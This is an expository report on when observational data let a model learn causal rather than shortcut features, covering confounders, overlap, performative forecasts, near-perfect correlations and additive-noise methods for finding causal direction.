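# When observational data can teach a model the right correlations: non-deterministic effects, unobserved confounders and variability

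## What it takes for data to show the right reason

Most machine-learning models train on observational data, such as photographs, scans, recordings and text that people gathered without deliberately setting any of the recorded quantities. In such data, the feature that makes an answer right usually appears alongside other features that don't. Cows are usually photographed on pasture and camels in desert, so a classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new inputs into categories) can tell them apart by either the animal or the ground. Both work on ordinary photographs, but only the animal identifies a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image networks that failed on such pictures.

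C is the core feature, the part of the input that the decision should be based on (here, the animal). S is the shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in training but isn't what the decision should be based on (here, the background). Y is the label that the model learns to predict, "cow" or "camel". Sometimes the data alone are enough to show that a model should rely on C, and sometimes they leave the question open or even favour S. This depends on whether causes fully determine their effects or leave room for chance, whether a common cause went unrecorded, and how much C and S vary separately.

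### Seeing and setting

*A Primer on Causal Analysis* (2018) calls data observational when the learner does not control the action it is trying to learn about. In an intervention, someone sets a variable from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. For example, leading a cow onto a beach and photographing it there is an intervention on the background. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) illustrate the difference with open umbrellas, which are good evidence of rain even though closing them does not stop it. They also describe an intermediate kind of data, which nobody manipulated on purpose but which was collected under circumstances that changed between batches, as between two hospitals. Each such setting is an environment, and differences between environments can partly substitute for an intervention.

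A structural causal model is a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything the equations leave out. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. Someone rolls two dice, U1 and U2, out of sight, and an observer records only their sum X = U1 + U2 and their difference Y = U1 − U2. The difference is zero with probability 1/6. An observer who sees X = 2 knows that both dice show a one, so P(Y = 0 | X = 2) = 1. If someone instead sets X to 2 regardless of the dice, the equation for Y doesn't change, so P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) is still 1/6, where "do" marks an intervention.

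The dice in this model are unobserved confounders because they affect both the sum and the difference, and the observer has no record of them. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, give the more practical example of a job-training programme. Motivated people are more likely to enrol, and they would also have been more likely to find work without the programme. If nobody measured motivation, the programme looks more effective than it is.

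A confounder recorded in the data causes much less trouble, because an analyst can compare people of equal motivation. But the comparison needs both enrolled and unenrolled people at each level of motivation. If every motivated applicant enrolled, there is no motivated person outside the programme to compare them with. Overlap is the requirement that every relevant combination of feature values appear in the data. For the animal classifier, the data must include some cows on sand and some camels on grass.

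A quantity is identifiable when unlimited data, together with stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. For example, if a coin flip decides who enters the training programme, the programme's average effect is identifiable. Because the definition already assumes unlimited data, collecting more of the same kind of data cannot make an unidentifiable quantity identifiable.

### One correlation, three structures

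Matthews (2000), in *Storks Deliver Babies (p= 0.008)*, compared the number of stork pairs with the number of human births in 17 European countries. Poland had 30,000 pairs and 610,000 births a year, while Denmark had 9 pairs and 59,000 births. The correlation across all 17 countries was 0.62, according to the data-journalism site Priceonomics. If storks and births were unrelated, a correlation at least that high would occur about once in 125 tries. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but several others remain.

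Schölkopf and colleagues list three possible explanations for the correlation between storks and births. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or a third factor such as economic development might drive both. Matthews's table also includes land area, an obvious candidate for the third factor, since a large country has room for more storks and more people. Each of these causal structures can produce every pattern of storks and births that the other two can, so data on those two variables alone can't distinguish them. To see how, suppose we classify each country as high or low on storks and on births, and 40% of countries are high on both, 40% are low on both, and 10% fall into each mixed group.

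| Structure | How it produces the data | Countries with many births, if someone brings storks to all of them | Countries with many storks, if all of them have a baby boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storks cause births | Half the countries have many storks; births follow storks in four countries out of five | 80% | 50% |
| Births cause storks | Half have many births; storks follow births in four out of five | 50% | 80% |
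| Development causes both | Half are developed; storks follow development always, births in four out of five | 50% | 50% |

All three rows yield the same 40, 40, 10 and 10 per cent but imply different results when someone acts, which is called observational equivalence. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) turns this into a short proof by contradiction. A method that uses only the observed distribution receives the same input each time, so to be right about the storks in every row it would have to return both 80% and 50% for that input.

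The general result behind this is the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues prove in the same chapter as the dice example. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, they sort questions into three layers: what one learns by seeing, what would happen if one acted, and what would have happened had things gone differently. For almost all structural causal models, data from a lower layer leave questions at a higher layer open. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from the whole space has zero probability of being one.

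The limit applies even to more powerful learners. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) built a class of neural networks that can represent any structural causal model exactly and proved that the theorem holds for them too. Many networks fit the observational data equally well but make different predictions about interventions, so even a perfect fit is no reason to choose one over another. The limit also holds without noise. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) treats a fully deterministic version of the problem, in which models agree on every recorded history but still differ under intervention.

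Assumptions help. If an analyst can draw even part of the causal graph (a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect), observational data are sometimes enough to work out the rest, and much of the chapter by Bareinboim and colleagues is about when this is possible. More variables also help. With three or more, some graphs imply independences that others do not, and the data can rule those others out. But Schölkopf and colleagues note that a chain from X1 through X2 to X3 implies the same independence as the reverse chain, so independence alone cannot distinguish the two.

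### Which reason counts as right

Nobody would call storks the right reason for a birth rate. For a cow on grass the verdict is less obvious than it looks, because people object to shortcuts on different grounds. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 machine-learning papers to find out what their authors meant by a "spurious" correlation. In statistics the word means non-causal, a correlation due to coincidence or to a third variable. Only 12 of the papers, or 4%, used it that way. The commonest complaint, in 126 papers, was that the correlation would not hold on new data. In 104 it was that the feature had no relevance to the task, in 80 that relying on it did harm, and in 53 that a human would not have used it. (A paper could count under several headings.)

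These meanings can disagree. Bell and Wang give the example of a wide tidal range, which goes with bright nights because the phase of the moon drives both. Holding back the tide would not darken the sky, so the correlation is spurious in the causal sense, but tide tables will predict brightness for as long as there is a moon. Relevance depends on the purpose. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) discusses a classifier that separates land birds from water birds, and notes that for someone sorting the pictures by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the distraction. A model that picked up a real sign of disease that no doctor notices would fail the test of human-likeness, but that would not make it a worse model.

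From here on, this report uses the causal reading. The animal is the right reason for the label because changing the animal would change which label is correct, while changing the ground would not. Diagnosis fits this reading slightly less well, because the disease causes the shadow on the film, not the other way round. The shadow still counts as the core feature because it comes from the disease and not from the clinic's habits.

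Many machine-learning papers call the shortcut feature a "confounder". *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recommends keeping that word for common causes, and by that usage the confounder in the bird example is the bird. The bird's characteristics determine both where it lives and what label it gets, which is why habitat and label are correlated. The same holds for cows. In these examples, at least, the common cause is visible in the photograph.

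### When the best predictor ignores the background

The animal example fits into a small structural causal model:

C = U_C

S = f(C, U_S)

Y = g(C, U_Y)

The animal is taken as given, and the background and the label each depend on the animal and on other factors. For now, we assume that the three noise terms are independent of one another and that both the animal and the background can be recognized in the photograph.

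The optimal predictor is the one with the lowest expected error on the training distribution, given unlimited data. If the predictor outputs probabilities, it is P(Y | C, S), the chance of each label given both features. In this model, Y is independent of S given C, so P(Y | C, S) = P(Y | C). The optimal predictor can therefore ignore the background, which adds no information about the label once the animal is known.

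That is only half of what is needed, because P(Y | C, S) is defined in the data only for combinations of C and S that occur there. Suppose a dataset has 500 photographs of cows, all on grass, and 500 of camels, all on sand. A rule that classifies by the animal makes no errors, and neither does one that classifies by the background. Y is independent of S given C, but it is also independent of C given S, so the photographs give no reason to prefer either rule. If 25 of the cows were on sand and 25 of the camels on grass, the animal rule would still make no errors, but the background rule would make 50.

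So the criterion has two parts. The optimal predictor ignores S when Y is independent of S given C, and the data determine that predictor only where C and S overlap. Any overlap is enough with unlimited data, however rare some combinations of C and S are, but in a real dataset it matters a great deal whether there are 50 examples of the rare combinations or two.

The criterion belongs to the first of Pearl's layers, seeing. It concerns the distribution of variables that the data contain, so the hierarchy theorem is not an obstacle. Concluding that C *causes* Y also requires assuming that no unobserved confounder links the two. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) makes the same separation for health records from several sites. Its theorems concern only conditional distributions, and the causal reading requires the added assumption that the same biological mechanism operates at every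 site. Its results are negative because the records do not include the patient's underlying state, and without it even the associational quantity cannot be determined. The same would be true of an image classifier if the cow were missing from the photograph.

### Where chance enters

Chance variation in U_S, the noise between the animal and its background, helps because it occasionally puts a cow on sand. If the background were a fixed function of the animal, there would be no overlap, and more photographs would not create any. The variation does not have to be truly random. A drought, a zoo or a farmer with land by the sea is enough, as long as whatever moved the cow does not separately influence the label.

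If there is no noise U_Y between the animal C and the label Y, the animal determines the label completely, so the background S adds no information about the label once the animal is known. Y is then independent of S given C, whatever hidden causes act on the background.

Suppose instead that annotators mislabel one photograph in ten at random. In the set with 50 animals out of place, the animal rule now disagrees with the recorded label on 100 photographs and the background rule on 140. No combination of the two rules disagrees on fewer than 100. The noise makes both rules less accurate, but the animal rule is still the more accurate one.

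Labeling errors become harmful when they are correlated with the background. Suppose the photographs come from two agencies, and the dataset doesn't record which. One works mainly in deserts and labels a fifth of its cows as camels, while the other works mainly on farms and makes no mistakes. If the desert agency took 90% of the photographs of cows on sand and 10% of those of cows on grass, then a cow on sand is labeled "camel" 18% of the time and a cow on grass 2%. The agency is an unobserved confounder of S and Y, which makes U_S and U_Y dependent, so the background now carries information about the label. The best single guess is still "cow" on either background, but the best probability differs. Since most classifiers are trained on probabilities, the optimal predictor uses the background as a shortcut. More data from the same two agencies would only make the model's estimates of these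 probabilities more precise.

The problem arises only when the hidden agency and the label errors are both present. Label noise can be harmless or ruinous, depending on what accompanies it.

When it is unclear which of two variables causes the other, as with storks and births, random noise can sometimes help identify the cause. Under certain assumptions about the form of the equations, the noise looks different depending on which variable is treated as the cause.

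### What the data determine and what training selects

Everything so far concerns the optimal predictor, but a real model is a particular network fitted to a finite sample by a particular training procedure. It can come to rely on S even where the data favour C, for instance because the shortcut is easier to learn. A model's reliance on the background therefore does not prove that the data failed to favour C.

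Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, and later surveys have built on this definition. They start with all possible decision rules. Some of these fit the training examples, some of those also work on new examples from the same source, and only some of those keep working when the source changes. Shortcuts fail only when the source changes, so an ordinary test set, split off at random from the same data, never exposes them.

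They demonstrated this with a network that tells stars from moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit the training data: the shape of the object, its position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People use shape, but the network, a plain one with three fully connected layers, used position. When the experimenters moved the objects, its accuracy fell to chance.

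By the criterion above, the network made no error. No star appeared in a moon's corner, so shape and position did not overlap, and the examples gave no reason to prefer one to the other. The preference came from the network's inductive bias, the assumptions built into a model, including its architecture. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have taken this shortcut. The same data could therefore have led to either rule, depending on the architecture.

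## Published forecasts: two inputs tied by a fixed rule

In the star-and-moon images, shape and position always varied together because the experimenters drew them that way. Inputs are also tied together whenever software calculates one from another and stores both. For example, a lender might use a formula to forecast late payment from an applicant's records, then set the interest rate based on the forecast. A higher rate makes the loan harder to repay, so the forecast may help cause the late payment it predicted. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls this outcome performativity. In its example, when a model predicts that students will not graduate, they receive extra help, which changes their chances of graduating.

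The applicant's features and the forecast may both cause the outcome, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes. This matters when the lender wants to replace its formula, because the old records show only how people fared under the old forecasts. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, ask when such records are enough to predict what would happen under new forecasts. They assume that the records include the forecasts, that a forecast affects only the person it is about, and that no unobserved confounder links forecast and outcome. These assumptions rule out confounding but leave a problem of overlap.

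### What the records determine

Let M(x, f) be the average outcome for people with features x if someone set their forecast to f. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that M is not identifiable when the forecast is a deterministic function of the features, unless the forecast has no effect or there is only one possible forecast. Their proof uses a second function, h(x, f) = M(x, r(x)), where r(x) is the lender's formula. This function ignores f and recomputes the old forecast from x. Every record has f = r(x), so h and M agree on every record, but they can disagree when a new formula gives somebody a different forecast. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of the field, treats this as an important obstacle in practice.

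A linear example makes the problem easier to see. Let X be an applicant's existing debts in thousands of dollars, F the forecast of how many days late the next payment will be, and Y the actual number of days, leaving out chance variation for now:

Y = aX + bF

F = cX

Substituting the second equation into the first gives Y = (a + bc)X, so the records determine only the sum a + bc, not a and b separately. Suppose the formula predicts four days of lateness per thousand dollars (c = 4), and payments do arrive four days late per thousand. At least three explanations fit these records.

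| Explanation | a | b | a + 4b | Lateness of someone who owes $3,000, if the lender sets the forecast to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt causes all the lateness | 4 | 0 | 4 | 12 days |
| Debt and forecast each cause half | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 6 days |
| The forecast causes all of it | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 days |

In the top row the forecast is a pure shortcut, since it correlates with lateness but doesn't cause any. The forecast is exactly right in all three rows, so its accuracy is not evidence of whether it causes lateness.

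Mendler-Dünner and colleagues simulated this situation. They took the features of nearly 200,000 Californians from census data and generated the outcomes themselves, so they knew the true effect of the forecast. A linear model trained on both features and forecasts put all the weight on the forecasts, as in the bottom row, although the true outcome depended on both. When they switched to a different forecasting model, the linear model made large errors and did worse than a model trained without the forecasts.

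A model that leaves out the forecasts and predicts Y from X alone learns a + bc, which is correct only as long as the lender keeps the same c. If the lender changes the formula, the model's error in the linear case grows with the square of b and with the average squared difference between the old and new forecasts. This error is unavoidable if nobody stored the forecasts, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues urge anyone collecting such data to log them.

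### Adding noise to the forecast

Now suppose the lender adds a random number N to each forecast, so that F = cX + N, and let U_Y be the chance variation in lateness. Then

Y = (a + bc)X + bN + U_Y

People with the same debts now receive different forecasts, and for each extra day in the forecast their payments arrive b days later on average. If N is independent of X and U_Y, a regression of Y on X and F recovers a and b separately. The standard error of the estimate of b, meaning its typical distance from the truth, is about

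σ_Y / (σ_N √n)

where σ_Y is the standard deviation of U_Y, σ_N that of N, and n the number of borrowers.

Suppose lateness varies by chance with a standard deviation of ten days, and the lender's noise has a standard deviation of one day. With 10,000 borrowers, the standard error of b is 0.1, which is small enough to distinguish 0.5 from 0 or 1. If the noise is only a tenth of a day, the standard error rises to 1, which is too large to distinguish them. Getting it back to 0.1 would take a million borrowers, because a tenfold cut in the noise requires a hundredfold increase in data. The standard error of a is larger, about 0.4 with 10,000 borrowers and one-day noise, because any error in b shifts a by four times as much in the opposite direction. The sum a + bc is easy to estimate in all these cases. The same arithmetic applies to two qualities that usually rise together in human preference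 data.

The noise must be independent of the unexplained part of lateness. Suppose it comes from loan officers, who adjust a forecast upwards after a worrying phone call that nobody records. If the adjustments have a correlation of just 0.05 with the unexplained part of lateness, the regression converges on b = 0.5 + 0.05 × 10 / 1 = 1, when the true value is 0.5. The lender would conclude that its forecasts cause all the lateness, and data on more borrowers would make it more confident in that conclusion. Smaller adjustments with the same correlation would increase the bias, because σ_N is in its denominator too, so a little separate variation gives weak protection when a confounder is also present.

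For the general case, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that random variation in the old forecasts identifies the outcome under any new formula whose forecasts stay within the range the old ones covered for each kind of person. Unbounded noise, which some privacy mechanisms add, covers every formula, while bounded noise covers only formulas close to the old one. In their census simulation, even slight noise was enough, though the standard-error formula predicts roughly that for about 200,000 records. With 5,000 records, the errors grew and became more variable as the new forecasts moved further from the old.

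Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that regulation makes it hard for a lender to set interest rates at random. They suggest two other sources of randomness. A decision that follows the forecast may be partly random even if the forecast isn't. The features may also be noisy measurements of something else, as when a college predicts performance from a test score. A lucky day raises the score and the forecast without raising the student's ability. Using this noise requires knowing something about how the measurement errors behave.

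Where random assignment is possible, its cost depends on the size of the effect. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning yes-or-no predictions by coin flip before anyone trains a model, then comparing outcomes between the two groups. This is an intervention, so it no longer counts as observational data. If the outcome occurs in a share p of one group and q of the other, their formula for the number of people needed in each group is

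N = 3.84 × [2(p + q) − (p + q)²] / [2(p − q)²]

at the usual 5% significance level. For default rates of 10% and 15% it gives about 336 people per group, and for 10% and 11% about 7,200. Even these are bare minimums, because the formula places the expected difference right at the threshold of significance, where a test misses it about half the time. Gower-Winter and Krempl call the effects too small for a given budget "regions of indistinguishability". In their simulations, some effects remained undetectable with 10,000 people per group.

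### Recovering the effect from a fixed formula

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also found two ways to identify the forecast's effect without randomness. Both rely on an assumption about the form of the equations instead of on overlap.

One relies on the forecasting formula being more complicated than the direct effect of the features, a condition they call overparameterization. Suppose debt affects lateness in a straight line, but the lender's formula is curved, F = cX + kX². Any other pair a′, b′ that fits the records must satisfy

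a′ + b′c = a + bc

b′k = bk

If k isn't zero, b′ must equal b, and then a′ must equal a. All the curvature in lateness has to come from the forecast, because by assumption nothing else is curved.

But if the direct effect of debt is slightly curved too, with an extra term mX², the regression gives b + m/k instead of b. It still fits the records perfectly, so we can't detect the mistake from them. The less curved the formula, the larger the error. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues argue that a real effect of features on outcomes is unlikely to have the same shape as a large machine-learning model. That assumption is reasonable, but we can't confirm it from the records.

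The other way works when the forecast takes only a few values, such as "low risk" and "high risk". An applicant just below the cut-off has almost the same debts as one just above it but gets a different forecast. If everything else changes smoothly with debt, the forecast must have caused any jump in lateness at the cut-off. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Overlap is still missing, because each level of debt goes with only one forecast, so the design relies on smoothness instead. The jump measures the effect only for people near the cut-off. To extend the estimate to everyone else, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that the forecast adds the same amount to the outcome whatever a person's features.

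In the census simulation, adding noise, using a curved formula or rounding the forecasts to four values was enough on its own to fix the earlier failure. The model trained on features and forecasts then did as well under the new forecasting model as a model trained on data generated under it. This confirms the theory under favourable conditions, because Mendler-Dünner and colleagues generated the outcomes from equations that met their assumptions.

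### Combinations that cannot occur and combinations that happened not to

*Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) distinguishes two reasons why a cell in a table of data can be empty. Positivity is another name for overlap. Deterministic positivity fails when some kind of person could not have taken the action under study. For example, a study of how pregnancy affects heart disease in everyone living in the United States would include many people who cannot become pregnant. Stochastic positivity fails when a combination is possible but doesn't appear in the sample. Zivich and colleagues treat deterministic failures as a problem of identifiability and stochastic failures as one of estimability, which concerns what a finite sample can support.

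Some cases fall in between. Doctors do not knowingly give penicillin to patients with a penicillin allergy, but mistakes happen, so the probability is tiny but not zero.

The two failures can look identical. Zivich and colleagues give a table in which all 15 people of one kind took the action, then describe two populations that could have produced it. In one, people of that kind always take the action. In the other, 1% of them do not, and the sample missed them. In the second population, 86% of samples of 15 such people would contain no exception, and it takes a sample of about 300 to have a 95% chance of including at least one. If the true probability of an exception is zero, no sample will contain one, however large, and an analyst can tell which population the sample came from only by using background knowledge.

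When the combination is impossible, Zivich and colleagues recommend restricting the population, asking about a different policy that leaves the impossible cases unchanged, or accepting a range of possible answers. The remaining option is to trust a model that extrapolates from other cells, as the curved forecasting formula required.

This division is less clear when variables are continuous. No two borrowers have the same debts, so most exact combinations are missing from any finite sample, and a model must fill the gaps. The lender's regression filled them by assuming straight lines. Flexible machine-learning methods also need some restriction of this kind. Zivich and colleagues report that, in the table of 15, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) gives usable estimates if every final group must contain at least ten people. With a minimum of five, it can estimate the probability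 of an unseen action as zero, and the calculation then divides by zero.

A correct causal graph does not make up for a combination of inputs missing from the data either. Kivva, Mokhtarian and colleagues (2022) show this in *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* with two yes-or-no inputs that are always equal and two yes-or-no outcomes. The outcomes match with probability 5/9 when both inputs are 0, and 4/9 when both are 1. In one model this probability depends on the first input, and in the other it depends on the second. Setting the first input to 0 and the second to 1 makes the outcomes match with probability 5/9 in the first model and 4/9 in the second. Both models have the same causal graph, and the effect would count as identifiable under Pearl's standard rules for calculating the effects of interventions from a graph. But the resulting formula conditions on an event of probability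 zero, so it has no value for this combination.

### When the correlation is almost perfect

A formula with no noise is the extreme case. In most datasets, one feature occasionally varies without the other, and the practical question is how often this needs to happen. *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (Xu, Zeng and Paisley, 2026) studied this for models that generate sound from video. The sound of a falling cup depends on the event and how far away it is, not on the cup's colour. The event is C, the appearance of the object is S and the sound is Y.

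Their first proposition covers perfect correlation, where every event has its own appearance. As in the lender's problem, training error can't distinguish a predictor that uses the appearance from one that uses the event. Here, the appearance is a shortcut with no effect of its own. With unlimited data, any share of examples in which the appearance and event don't match would distinguish the two predictors.

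Xu and colleagues then measured the effect of limited training. They used eight events and eight appearances, encoded as lists of numbers instead of real footage. Each training example had the appearance that belonged to its event with probability ρ, and otherwise one of the eight at random. At test time, appearance was independent of the event. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted sound on the test data. An error of about 0.001 matches the model's performance on its own training distribution.

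| Length of training | ρ = 0.80 | ρ = 0.90 | ρ = 0.95 | ρ = 0.99 | ρ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 steps | 0.0033 | 0.0049 | 0.0099 | 0.0519 | 0.1046 |
| 1,500 steps | 0.0018 | 0.0021 | 0.0028 | 0.0216 | 0.1131 |
| 6,000 steps | 0.0010 | 0.0011 | 0.0012 | 0.0015 | 0.1320 |

Up to 0.95, more training removed the shortcut almost completely. At 0.99 it did too, but only after 6,000 steps, and a model stopped at 400 would have appeared to rely heavily on the shortcut. At 1.00, more training strengthened the shortcut. The error didn't fall, but how much it rose is uncertain, since the table has no error bars and a separate run in the same paper gives 0.18 after 3,000 steps.

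At ρ = 0.99, fewer than one example in a hundred has the wrong appearance for its event. That is about two mismatches in each batch of 256, the batch size Xu and colleagues used in their main experiment. If they used it here too, the model had trained on roughly 900 mismatches after 400 steps and 13,000 after 6,000 steps. The model at 0.95 had trained on about 17,000 after 1,500 steps, and the one at 0.80 on about 18,000 after 400. The errors at these last three points are 0.0015, 0.0028 and 0.0033, which are fairly close given how different the correlations are. So below 1.00, the number of mismatches seems to matter more than their share. A nearly perfect correlation is largely a problem of sample size, whereas a perfect one produces no mismatches however long training lasts.

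The exceptions also have to cover each kind of event. When Xu and colleagues varied appearance for only some of the events, the model relied on the shortcut for exactly the others. Its test error was 0.049 on those and 0.0012 on the events with varied appearance. Plenty of variety in one part of a dataset, or in one of several pooled robot datasets, does not guarantee any in another.

The requirement is stricter when there are several shortcuts. In a version with three appearance factors, each perfectly matched to the event, randomizing two left the test error at 0.20, while randomizing all three reduced it to 0.0001. When each factor predicted the event only 80% of the time, randomizing just one reduced the error from 0.0040 to 0.0005.

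When the event and the appearance were perfectly correlated, which one the model used depended on which was easier to detect. Xu and colleagues had deliberately made the event harder to detect. As they strengthened its signal, the test error fell steadily from 0.26 to 0.0027, although the data gave no reason to prefer the event. As with stars and moons, the preference came from the learner. Making the network 400 times larger did not help, which fits the view that the data lacked the necessary information.

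A theoretical result gives a reason not to assume that a small amount of overlap is enough in practice. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a small neural network trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network slightly after each batch of examples. The correct label depends on whether two binary inputs differ, so neither input is useful alone. A third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label in all but a small share of cases. The labels contain no noise and all combinations of inputs occur, so with unlimited data the optimal predictor ignores the shortcut.

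Without the shortcut, the network can learn the correct rule from a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of inputs. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that when the shortcut is present and exceptions are rare enough, training on that many examples leaves the network following the shortcut. As the number of inputs grows, its accuracy approaches 100% on cases where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% on the exceptions. The theorem requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as inputs are added. For a constant share, they have only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns the correct rule but retains the shortcut. The number of exceptions a model needs therefore depends partly on how hard the correct rule is to learn, so a figure from the audio-video experiment can't be assumed to hold for another task.

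Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are artificial. They had to build the correlation themselves, because measuring reliance on a shortcut requires knowing what the shortcut is, and they do not know how often real audio-video collections contain correlations this strong. They also tested MMAudio, an existing model that generates sound for real video, but could not establish whether it relies on colour in particular, because it is sensitive to almost any disturbance of its input. Removing the colour from a clip changed the category of the generated sound 62% of the time and rotating the colours changed it 54% of the time, but random noise of the same overall magnitude changed it 60% and 65% of the time.

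## Cause-and-effect pairs: what noise reveals about direction

The lender knew that debts determined the forecast because its own software calculated the forecast from the debts. With many datasets, people don't know the causal direction in advance. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) presents a benchmark of 100 pairs of variables whose direction is already known. The pairs come from 37 datasets in fields such as meteorology, medicine and economics. One pair is the altitude and average temperature of weather stations. An algorithm receives each pair as two unlabeled columns of numbers and has to decide which variable causes the other.

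As the stork example showed, we can't tell from two columns of data which variable causes the other without further assumptions. Mooij and colleagues assume no hidden common cause and no feedback, so either the first variable causes the second or the second causes the first. They also need an assumption about the form of the equations, and the most successful one concerns noise.

### Why direction matters

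Within a dataset of weather stations, altitude and temperature can each be used to predict the other. But cooling a station does not raise its altitude. A model that infers altitude from temperature can therefore be accurate and still be wrong if read as a claim that temperature causes altitude.

Such a model is also less stable. Suppose 90% of valley stations and 10% of mountain stations count as warm. In a country with half of its stations in valleys, a warm station has a 90% chance of being in a valley. In a country with only a tenth of its stations in valleys, the chance is 50%. The prediction from cause to effect doesn't change, because a valley station is warm 90% of the time in both countries.

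Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, trace this difference to independence of mechanism and input, the assumption that the process turning a cause into its effect contains no information about how common each value of the cause is. For example, air cools with height in the same way wherever people build weather stations. If the assumption holds, extra unlabeled inputs can't help a model predict an effect from its cause, because the distribution of the inputs contains no information about the mechanism, but they may help a model predict a cause from its effect. Results from three earlier studies supported this.

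The strokes of a handwritten 7 are an effect of the label, which here is the digit the writer intended, but they are still the core feature. The same is true of the shadow that a disease leaves on a film. If somebody colours each digit according to its label, the colour is also an effect of the label, but it is a shortcut. So knowing the causal direction isn't always enough to identify the core feature.

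### A worked example with additive noise

In an additive noise model, the effect is a function of the cause plus noise that is independent of the cause:

Y = f(X) + N

To test whether X could be the cause, an algorithm estimates the average Y for each value of X and subtracts it from the actual Y to get the residual. If the model is right, the residual is the noise, so its distribution is the same for every X. The algorithm then repeats this with X and Y swapped and chooses the direction in which the residual depends less on the supposed cause.

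For example, let X be 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and let Y = X + N, where a coin flip sets N to 0 or 1. In the forward direction, the average Y for a given X is X + 0.5, so the residual is −0.5 or +0.5 with equal probability, whatever X is. The table shows the backward direction.

| Y | Share of the data | Possible values of X | Average X | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
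| 1 | 1/4 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 or +0.5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 or +0.5 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 2 or 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 or +0.5 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The backward residual depends on Y, because it is always zero at the two ends and never zero in between. Subtracting something other than the average wouldn't help, since that shifts the residuals without changing how many values they take. The average residual is zero in every row, so the residual and Y are uncorrelated. A test for correlation alone would miss the dependence, so the method needs a test of full independence.

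All the evidence about direction comes from the top and bottom rows, which hold a quarter of the data. If X ranged from 0 to 99 instead, these rows would hold only 1% of the data, and the algorithm would need a larger sample to find the direction.

Now suppose N is always 1. Then Y = X + 1 and X = Y − 1, so the residual is zero in both directions and the asymmetry disappears.

None of this contradicts the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, because a mechanism running from Y to X can produce the same table. It would draw Y with the probabilities in the second column, then set X to 0 if Y is 0, to 3 if Y is 4, and otherwise choose Y − 1 or Y with equal probability. The noise therefore disappears at the ends of the range. Mooij and colleagues rule out this mechanism by assumption, arguing that a cause and a mechanism would have to match in a special way to produce data that fit an additive-noise model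 in the wrong direction. They describe this as an empirical assumption and do not claim to know how often it holds.

### When noise reveals nothing

Even additive noise is uninformative if f is a straight line and both X and N follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Suppose X has mean 0 and variance 1, and Y = X + N, where N also has mean 0 and variance 1. Then Y has variance 2, and we can write

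X = Y/2 + N′

where N′ has variance 1/2 and is independent of Y. Both equations describe the same data, and both have additive, independent noise. They still disagree about interventions. If someone sets Y to 2, the average of X remains 0 under the first equation but becomes 1 under the second.

The direction can be identified with a linear f if X or N isn't Gaussian, and with Gaussian noise if f is curved, apart from rare exceptions. It can also be identified by assuming that X and N have the same variance. In the example they do, while in the reverse direction the variances are 2 and 1/2, so only the forward model satisfies the assumption. However, this assumption depends on the units of measurement, so recording Y in feet instead of metres would break it.

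### How fixed relationships mislead independence tests

With three or more variables, algorithms often test instead whether two variables are independent given a third. PC, a standard algorithm, starts by linking every pair of variables, then deletes the link between any two that are independent given some of the others. It relies on faithfulness, the assumption that variables are independent only where the causal graph implies that they are.

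In the version of the loan example where debt affects lateness only through the forecast, the variables form a chain, X → Y → Z, where X is now the debt, Y the forecast and Z the lateness. If the lender adds noise to its forecasts, X and Z are independent given Y, because debt provides no further information about lateness once the forecast is known. But Y and Z are dependent given X, because people with the same debts receive different forecasts, which affect when they pay. PC correctly deletes the link between debt and lateness and keeps the other two.

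If the forecast is a fixed function of debt, Y = f(X), everyone with the same debts receives the same forecast. Given X, Y is constant and therefore independent of everything, including Z, so PC also deletes the link between forecast and lateness. Lateness is left with no links, even though it rises with both other variables. Every independence test was correct. The error comes from PC's assumption of faithfulness, which doesn't hold here, so a larger sample would not correct it.

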